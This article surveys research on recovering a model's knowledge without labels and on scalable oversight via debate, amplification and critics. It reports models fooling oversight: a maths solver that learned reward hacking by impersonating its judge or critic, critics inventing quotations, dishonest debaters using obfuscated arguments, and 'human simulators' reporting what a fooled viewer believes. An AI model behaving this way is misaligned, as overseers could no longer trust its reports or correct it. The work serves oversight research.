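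In a second, subtler test, Alice dislikes capitalism, so in the prompt's examples she gives the wrong topic for any text about a company. The prompt didn't include her answer for the new text. When that text was about a company, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the answer she would have given, though they did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. Methods without the consistency loss mostly gave the correct topic, and the effect was also weaker in a model with extra training in following instructions.

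More constraints would eliminate the "Banana" feature, since it has nothing to do with what a sentence means. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that these constraints would eliminate the feature for Alice's opinion, because a person's beliefs are also largely consistent. Burns had suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so people could examine each one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet.

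The diamond in the vault raises the same problem. A viewer fooled by a glass copy believes that the diamond is in the vault, that it isn't in the thief's bag, and that anyone who opened the vault would find it. These beliefs don't contradict each other, so a human simulator that reports them would satisfy every logical constraint.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. They illustrate it with four claims:

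- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to label these four claims true or false. Logic requires one true claim in each opposing pair, which leaves four possible labelings. One of those favours both honesty and hacking, and another favours both lying and correct code, so the labels on one pair poorly predict those on the other. The remaining two are coherent, but one of them treats everything harmful as harmless. The model gives that one a lower probability because it has learned what "harmless" and "true" mean. Choosing among the four labelings therefore depends on the model's own expectations.

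The predictability score is the sum of the logarithms of the labels' probabilities. If the model gives each of the four labels a 90% chance given the other three, the sum is 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.42. At 50% each, it is about −2.77. ICM multiplies the predictability score by a constant and subtracts the number of contradictions.

Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks a case, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the result if the score rises. It sometimes also keeps a result that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. The researchers then train or prompt the model with the finished labels.

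| Task | Labels used for comparison | Accuracy with those labels | Accuracy with ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | Correct | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | Correct | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | One person's judgement of each pair | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | Correct | 80.5% | 79.7% |

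On the first three tasks, CCS reached 67%, 63% and 53%. Of the four tasks, the one using blog posts is the closest to a concept people can't apply. Five people who tried it were right about 60% of the time, and the correct labels came from the bloggers' own descriptions of themselves. The result for helpful replies is harder to interpret because the "correct" answer is a majority vote of four people. ICM predicted that vote better than training on individual judgements did, but it may have reproduced any mistake the four people shared.

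Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. The resulting assistant did about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

They then constructed a task on which ICM should fail. The prompt asked which of two poems was better, but the correct answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing. Anyone told the rule could have applied it in seconds, so the difficulty was not in recognising instances. The labels that best fitted the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun, and no logical constraint favoured the sun over anything else.

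Removing the logical constraints from ICM made it only moderately worse at spotting misconceptions. The constraints were essential for the chatbot replies, where the search nearly always gave every case the same label without them. They mainly serve to prevent such trivial solutions, and the researchers credit predictability for most of the method's success.

### Where the supervision comes from

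Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that when nobody supplies labels, the information about what is correct comes from the model's earlier training. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole set, and show that ICM optimises a closely related quantity.

The most coherent set need not contain the most popular individual answers. In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one of them. The rest divide among four other combinations, at 17.5% each. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more popular than mayonnaise, at 35%. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, so it is the most coherent.

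They also prove a guarantee for a method that balances coherence against agreement with some correct labels. With probability 1 − δ, its accuracy is at least:

1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

N is the number of correct labels, and G is about twice the number of bits needed to describe all the correct answers using the model's probabilities. With 10,000 correct labels and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy is about 80% if the answers take 100 bits and about 37% if they take 1,000. So a model that already assigns high probability to the correct answers needs far fewer labels. But the formula gives no guarantee when N is zero, and Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when coherence is enough without any labels.

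### Harder datasets

Most tests of these methods used data on which the correct answer was unusually easy to find. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built datasets without three of the features that made it easy. They tested CCS and related probes, probes trained on correct labels for an easier task, and a prompting method that needs less compute than ICM and produces labels about as accurate.

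| Challenge | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another feature is more salient than truth | Maths solutions with a professor's opinion added; political statements; online comments | Most methods followed the more salient feature |
| Nearly all training cases have the same answer | Sequences of computer commands, 99% or 100% of them safe | AUC no higher than 0.75 for any method that trained on the commands |
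| Some questions have no right answer | Maths solutions mixed with claims about what governments ought to do | Scores for the political claims were about as confident as those for maths |

In the maths problems, the professor endorsed one of two solutions at random, and most methods lost over ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that a method's errors depend on how prominently the model represents the distracting feature.

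The political statements had separate labels for whether they were accurate and whether they were left-wing. When the prompt asked which were left-wing, every method's answers mostly matched that concept. When it asked which were factually correct, every method except one, which combined many probes, still gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Even when the prompt asked about sexual content, most methods tracked whether a comment was toxic at least about as well as whether it was sexually explicit. Unlike in the poem test, the researchers had named the intended concept, but most methods still found another one.

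The results for unbalanced data were mixed. Probes trained on easier labels don't use the commands for training. They reached 0.87 with the larger of two models but only 0.67 with the smaller. On maths, CCS did badly when every training solution was right but surprisingly well when every one was wrong, although in that case subtracting the averages should have removed the difference between true and false.

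The political claims about what ought to happen should have received middling scores. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths solutions. This share would approach 100% if the political claims all scored in the middle of the range. It would be 50% if the two groups had identical scores. The share stayed below 60% for every method that lacked correct labels for the task, so a confident score did not indicate that a question had an answer.

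Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, proposed grouping similar pairs and subtracting each group's average to remove distracting features before training a probe. Canavan and colleagues found that this didn't appreciably help with the professor's opinion. Combining several probes, or adding correct labels from an easier task, helped in some tests but not reliably.

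They didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, and mixing sums with political opinions is artificial. But their warning that a probe can fail silently doesn't depend on these details. A probe that sorts statements by political leaning can be confident and consistent, and the researchers knew it had failed only because they had the fact-checkers' labels.

### True, or merely plausible

These methods depend on truth being salient to the model, and *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that its salience can change abruptly during training. The study tested versions of two open model families saved at different points in pretraining. Each prompt contained correctly labeled claims that were obviously true or obviously false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to judge claims that sound wrong but are true,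 such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, or claims that sound right but are false, such as that frogs are reptiles.

The labelled examples fit both "is true" and "sounds true", and the models alternated between the two. A version that tracked truth could soon be followed by one that tracked plausibility, and the models did not improve steadily from version to version.

Another of the study's tests shows the size of these swings most clearly. The prompt contained sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that broke the pattern. A 32-billion-parameter model got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout. Larger models were right more often, and averaging the weights of several versions reduced the swings, but neither removed them.

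The researchers suspect that general and superficial ways of solving a problem compete for limited space in the network, and that recent training data determines which one dominates. If so, the concept that a label-free method recovers could depend partly on when the developers stopped training. Checking for contradictions wouldn't reveal which concept the method had recovered, because when a claim sounds true, its negation usually sounds false.

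### Concepts that constraints can single out

CCS uses only negation, which works the same way for every yes-or-no concept, so it can't distinguish one from another. A definition may imply much more specific constraints.

| Concept | A constraint people can state | What else satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| True statement | Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true | Any feature that splits the pairs |
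| Prime number | A number above 1 is prime exactly if no smaller prime divides it | Nothing |
| Diamond in the vault | The diamond is in only one place at a time | What a fooled viewer believes |
| Drug that helped Ana | Individual effects must fit the recorded outcomes | Saying that it helped Ben instead |
| Tall person | Anyone taller than a tall person is tall | Every other cutoff |

A number greater than 1 is prime exactly when no smaller prime divides it, and this constraint determines every label. The number 2 must be prime because no prime is smaller, and each later label depends on earlier ones. Labelling 91 "prime" would mean denying that 7 is prime, since 7 divides 91, but 7 has no smaller prime divisor. Checking labels for logical consistency therefore rules out "looks prime to people" but not "looks safe on camera".

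In the game of taking one, two or three counters, the labels of all the other piles depend on the label of the empty pile. The losing piles are the multiples of four only because an empty pile counts as a loss. Without that rule, someone could label the empty pile a win and piles of 1, 5, 9 and so on losses. Those labels satisfy the rules for every non-empty pile, but they are correct for a different game, in which whoever takes the last counter loses.

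Checking chess labels requires slightly more than the rules about winning moves. Under those rules alone, two positions could each count as a win for White only because play can go back and forth between them. Including the number of moves to checkmate in each label prevents this, since that number must fall as White carries out the win. Any complete set of labels that contains a mistake then breaks a rule somewhere, and a checker can find the violation by comparing one position with those one move away. But the seven-piece tables are so large that a few spot checks would probably miss an isolated mistake.

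Constraints can therefore completely replace labels for concepts whose definitions determine their instances, if people can write the constraints down and check enough of them. A program can often label instances of these concepts anyway, at least in principle. For the diamond, constraints are useful mainly when they connect the hidden fact to something people can observe. A diamond scratches glass and a glass copy generally doesn't, so a failed scratch test would contradict the label "diamond", though somebody would still have to go into the vault to do the test.

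## Can people check hard labels with a strong model's help?

A strong model might point out mistakes in chess labels that spot checks would miss. But people can't assume the model is right, so researchers have proposed rewarding a second model for exposing the first one's mistakes.

### One line of play

Two models can help a judge test whether White wins from a given chess position with best play. One model, the claimant, plays White to support its claim that White wins, and the other, the critic, plays Black. The judge labels the position a win for White if White checkmates Black, and rejects the claim if the game ends any other way or exceeds an agreed number of moves.

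Suppose the claimant says White can force checkmate in three moves, and suppose Black always has 30 legal replies. White moves three times and Black twice, so a full check must cover 30 × 30 = 900 lines of play. The judge sees only one line of five moves and needs to know only how the pieces move and what checkmate is. Even for the seven-piece position that takes 549 moves to win, the judge would have to follow only 1,097 moves.

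Playing the moves out also works better than explaining them, because a dishonest adviser can say anything an honest one can. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) points out that the best moves can look weird to people, so an honest adviser may have to find moves that both are strong and look strong.

All this assumes optimal play, meaning that neither model ever misses a better move. Suppose the position is a draw, but only one of Black's 30 replies saves the game. If the critic overlooks that reply, the judge sees five legal moves ending in checkmate and mislabels the position. If a claim is true but the claimant blunders, the judge rejects it. Two copies of the same model may also overlook the same reply, much as KataGo, after training against itself, misjudged large rings of its own stones.

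### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed handling arguments in the same way, with Go as its example of a game. Two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model said the most useful true things, and each model is trained to win. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two models debating where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one of the many possible sequences of arguments about the two places, and that sequence is good evidence only if both models choose their best replies. The central claim Irving and colleagues make is that lying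 in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

They also describe a debate about counting primes. Suppose the claimant says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The critic asks for the count in each half of the range, rejects the false count, and repeats this on that half.

| Disputed range | Claimed number of primes | Claimed split | Half the critic rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 26 | 15 + 11 | 50 to 99 |
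| 50 to 99 | 11 | 6 + 5 | 75 to 99 |
| 75 to 99 | 5 | 2 + 3 | 88 to 99 |
| 88 to 99 | 3 | 2 + 1 | 88 to 93 |
| 88 to 93 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 91 to 93 |
| 91 to 93 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 91 |

The judge checks six additions and divides 91 by 7. For all the numbers up to 10¹⁸, about 60 splits would be enough.

Irving and colleagues prove that when both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial-time calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of question types that a computer can answer with memory no greater than a fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. This class includes Go with a limit on the number of turns. The proof doesn't cover chess on ever larger boards without the fifty-move rule, where a single game might last exponentially many moves. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the judge doesn't have to read the whole debate, and the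 number of steps to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, which splits up questions without using an opponent. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model, and combines their answers. The model then trains on the combined answers. At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only the simplest questions. Once the model has learned those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and so on.

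To count the primes below 100 using amplification, the person would ask one copy of the model to count those below 50 and another to count the rest, then add the two counts. A debate would cover only the half in dispute. Amplification needs both answers, but the copies don't argue opposing sides.

The researchers tried this on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network. A fixed program, rather than a person, split the questions. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. So if someone knows how to break down a concept, that can replace nearly all the labels. The experiment doesn't show whether people could break down realistic questions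 in this way.

### Errors that neither side can find

The critic in the prime-counting debate always knew which half contained the false count, but when people debated physics questions in the experiments described in *Debate update*, the honest side often didn't know where the error was. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

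Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number, and so has to guess which range to challenge. The dishonest debater then splits that range again. The small range the judge finally checks will almost certainly contain no factor.

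Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that a proof about primality tests is much easier to check than a search for factors. They found no similar way to expose the physics arguments. To build such an argument, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many such picks, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

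Honest arguments can look just as fragile. Two of them had about 30 steps each when less than half of the argument was written out. If an argument has 60 steps that must all hold, and errors are independent, a judge has to be about 99.8% sure of each step to be 90% sure of the conclusion. An expert may be rightly confident without going through those steps, because they have concepts and experience that a layperson lacks. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same problem for AI systems, whose own calculation may be short even when the version people can judge is too long to produce.

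### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the critic find the error. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives a probability for each. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The two models continue with that subclaim until they reach one a person can judge. The prover gains if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it is wrong.

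Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator can then assign each subclaim a probability of 90% and the whole argument a probability of zero. If the prover picks a subclaim and challenges 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 in the tenth. Because the prover can't find the false subclaim either, its average gain is zero.

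An honest prover can win only if it can answer every subclaim in its argument correctly. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't cause a large error in the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number, preferably small.

For example, suppose the claim is that most of twelve studies find that a drug works, and eight of them do. Overturning two of the eight at random leaves a tie, so the claim is certain to fail. Each of the eight had a 25% chance of being overturned, so ρ is 4. A claim that all 30 of Black's replies lose is much less stable. If each reply has a 1% chance of saving the game and no two ever both save it, the claim fails 30% of the time, so ρ is 30.

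The reward guaranteed to an honest prover is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels of splitting. With three levels, that is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/810,000 if ρ is 30. The protocol rejects a true claim that has no stable argument, because it can't distinguish that claim from a false one with an equally fragile argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this safer than accepting a false claim.

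Three new co-authors found and corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability. The theorem applies to models that have learned to play almost perfectly. It doesn't show how many true claims have stable arguments in practice, or whether ordinary training would find the right strategies.

### When the judge lacks information

In Irving and colleagues' own small experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that received only six of them. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The programs could choose misleading pixels but couldn't change them.

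Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with text in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. Two language models that had the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and a program marked which of their quotations were really in the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single model, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

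| Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, the model judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. This fits the hope that telling the truth is an advantage against an opponent. But the verified quotations also gave judges facts they could rely on without reading the story.

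People are easier to mislead when they depend on the debaters' account of the facts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories they hadn't read. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to include jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early claim for the judge to fix on. Verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it accused the real culprit.

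The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a random fallacy or piece of jargon would probably have less effect than those in the study. But training a model to win debates would also favor whatever sways its judges.

### When the judge lacks skill

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In some tasks, an article was hidden from the judge. In others, the judge saw everything but was a weaker model, much as a chess judge might see the whole position but be unable to work out who wins. Debate led to more accurate judgements than a single adviser on all nine tasks. Compared with a weak judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when there was a hidden article. In tasks without one, such as mathematics and logic, the advantage was small or absent.

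*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when a critic helps a weak judge assess a stronger model's solutions. The strong model solved a programming problem or a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract patterns in grids, and the critic agreed or disagreed with the solution. The judge could always see the problem and the solution. Its score gave equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions. In three of five model pairings, the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the solver. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

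Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, a critic might name an input that makes a program fail, so the judge has to work through only that input. In the pairings where debate didn't help, judges tended to take the critic's disagreement as evidence without checking it. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can't establish a general rule. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement had no measurable benefit.

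Some judges may do better when two models work through their disagreement together instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this method, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

### Training with a critic

Those experiments tested finished models, but a label used in training also affects what the next model learns. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition-style maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions included comments impersonating the judge or the critic.

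The researchers then added a critic whose reward rose as the judge's approval of the solution fell. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Developers without an answer key might value the stability more than the higher peak, because they couldn't tell when to stop training.

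This worked only with a 150-word limit on each criticism. Without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and the judge often believed them. With the weaker judge, letting the solver reply improved the judgements, whereas Elasky and colleagues found that further rounds made no difference.

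In another test, the researchers trained the critic using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. Even a critic that can identify the correct label may therefore fail to convince the judge of it.

### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on claims about ten little-known technologies, such as mirror life. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, and each participant picked a statement before and after reading one debate. The researchers also used language models as judges.

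| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

A single adviser didn't help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate clearly did, but individuals' accuracy afterwards, 57.6%, wasn't reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing, because the percentages fit a sample of only 92 people, going from 38 correct answers to 53. Participants who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of the judgements were that confident. Among the models, the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant, but the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could have been due to chance.

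*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with a single adviser. When the single adviser argued against what people already believed, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) provides some direct evidence about whether lying is harder. Language models were as good at persuading unsure people of falsehoods as of truths, and false claims were less successful only with people already confident of the truth. People asked to judge cases they can't label themselves will usually be unsure. The models had no opponent to expose them, so this wasn't a test of debate, but it suggests that most of the protection against false claims has to come from the critic.

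### Where the argument has to end

A debate needs to end with something the judge can label without help, such as checkmate in a chess game, the number 91 in the argument about primes, or a verified quotation in a debate about a story. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

For the diamond in the vault, a critic could expose any tampering that leaves a trace people can check, including tricks they would never have noticed by themselves. It might point out that a shadow in the video hasn't moved for six hours, or that a cable runs from the screen to a recorder instead of the camera, and a guard could go and look.

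But a thief who controls the camera may also control everything else the judge can inspect. If two models debate whether the vault holds the diamond or a glass copy, and nobody can get in to test it, the judge has to choose the story that sounds more likely. Training on that verdict rewards a model for predicting what people will believe, as a human simulator does. The judge also can't settle a debate about whether the drug helped Ana, even if both models' quotes from her medical records are accurate.
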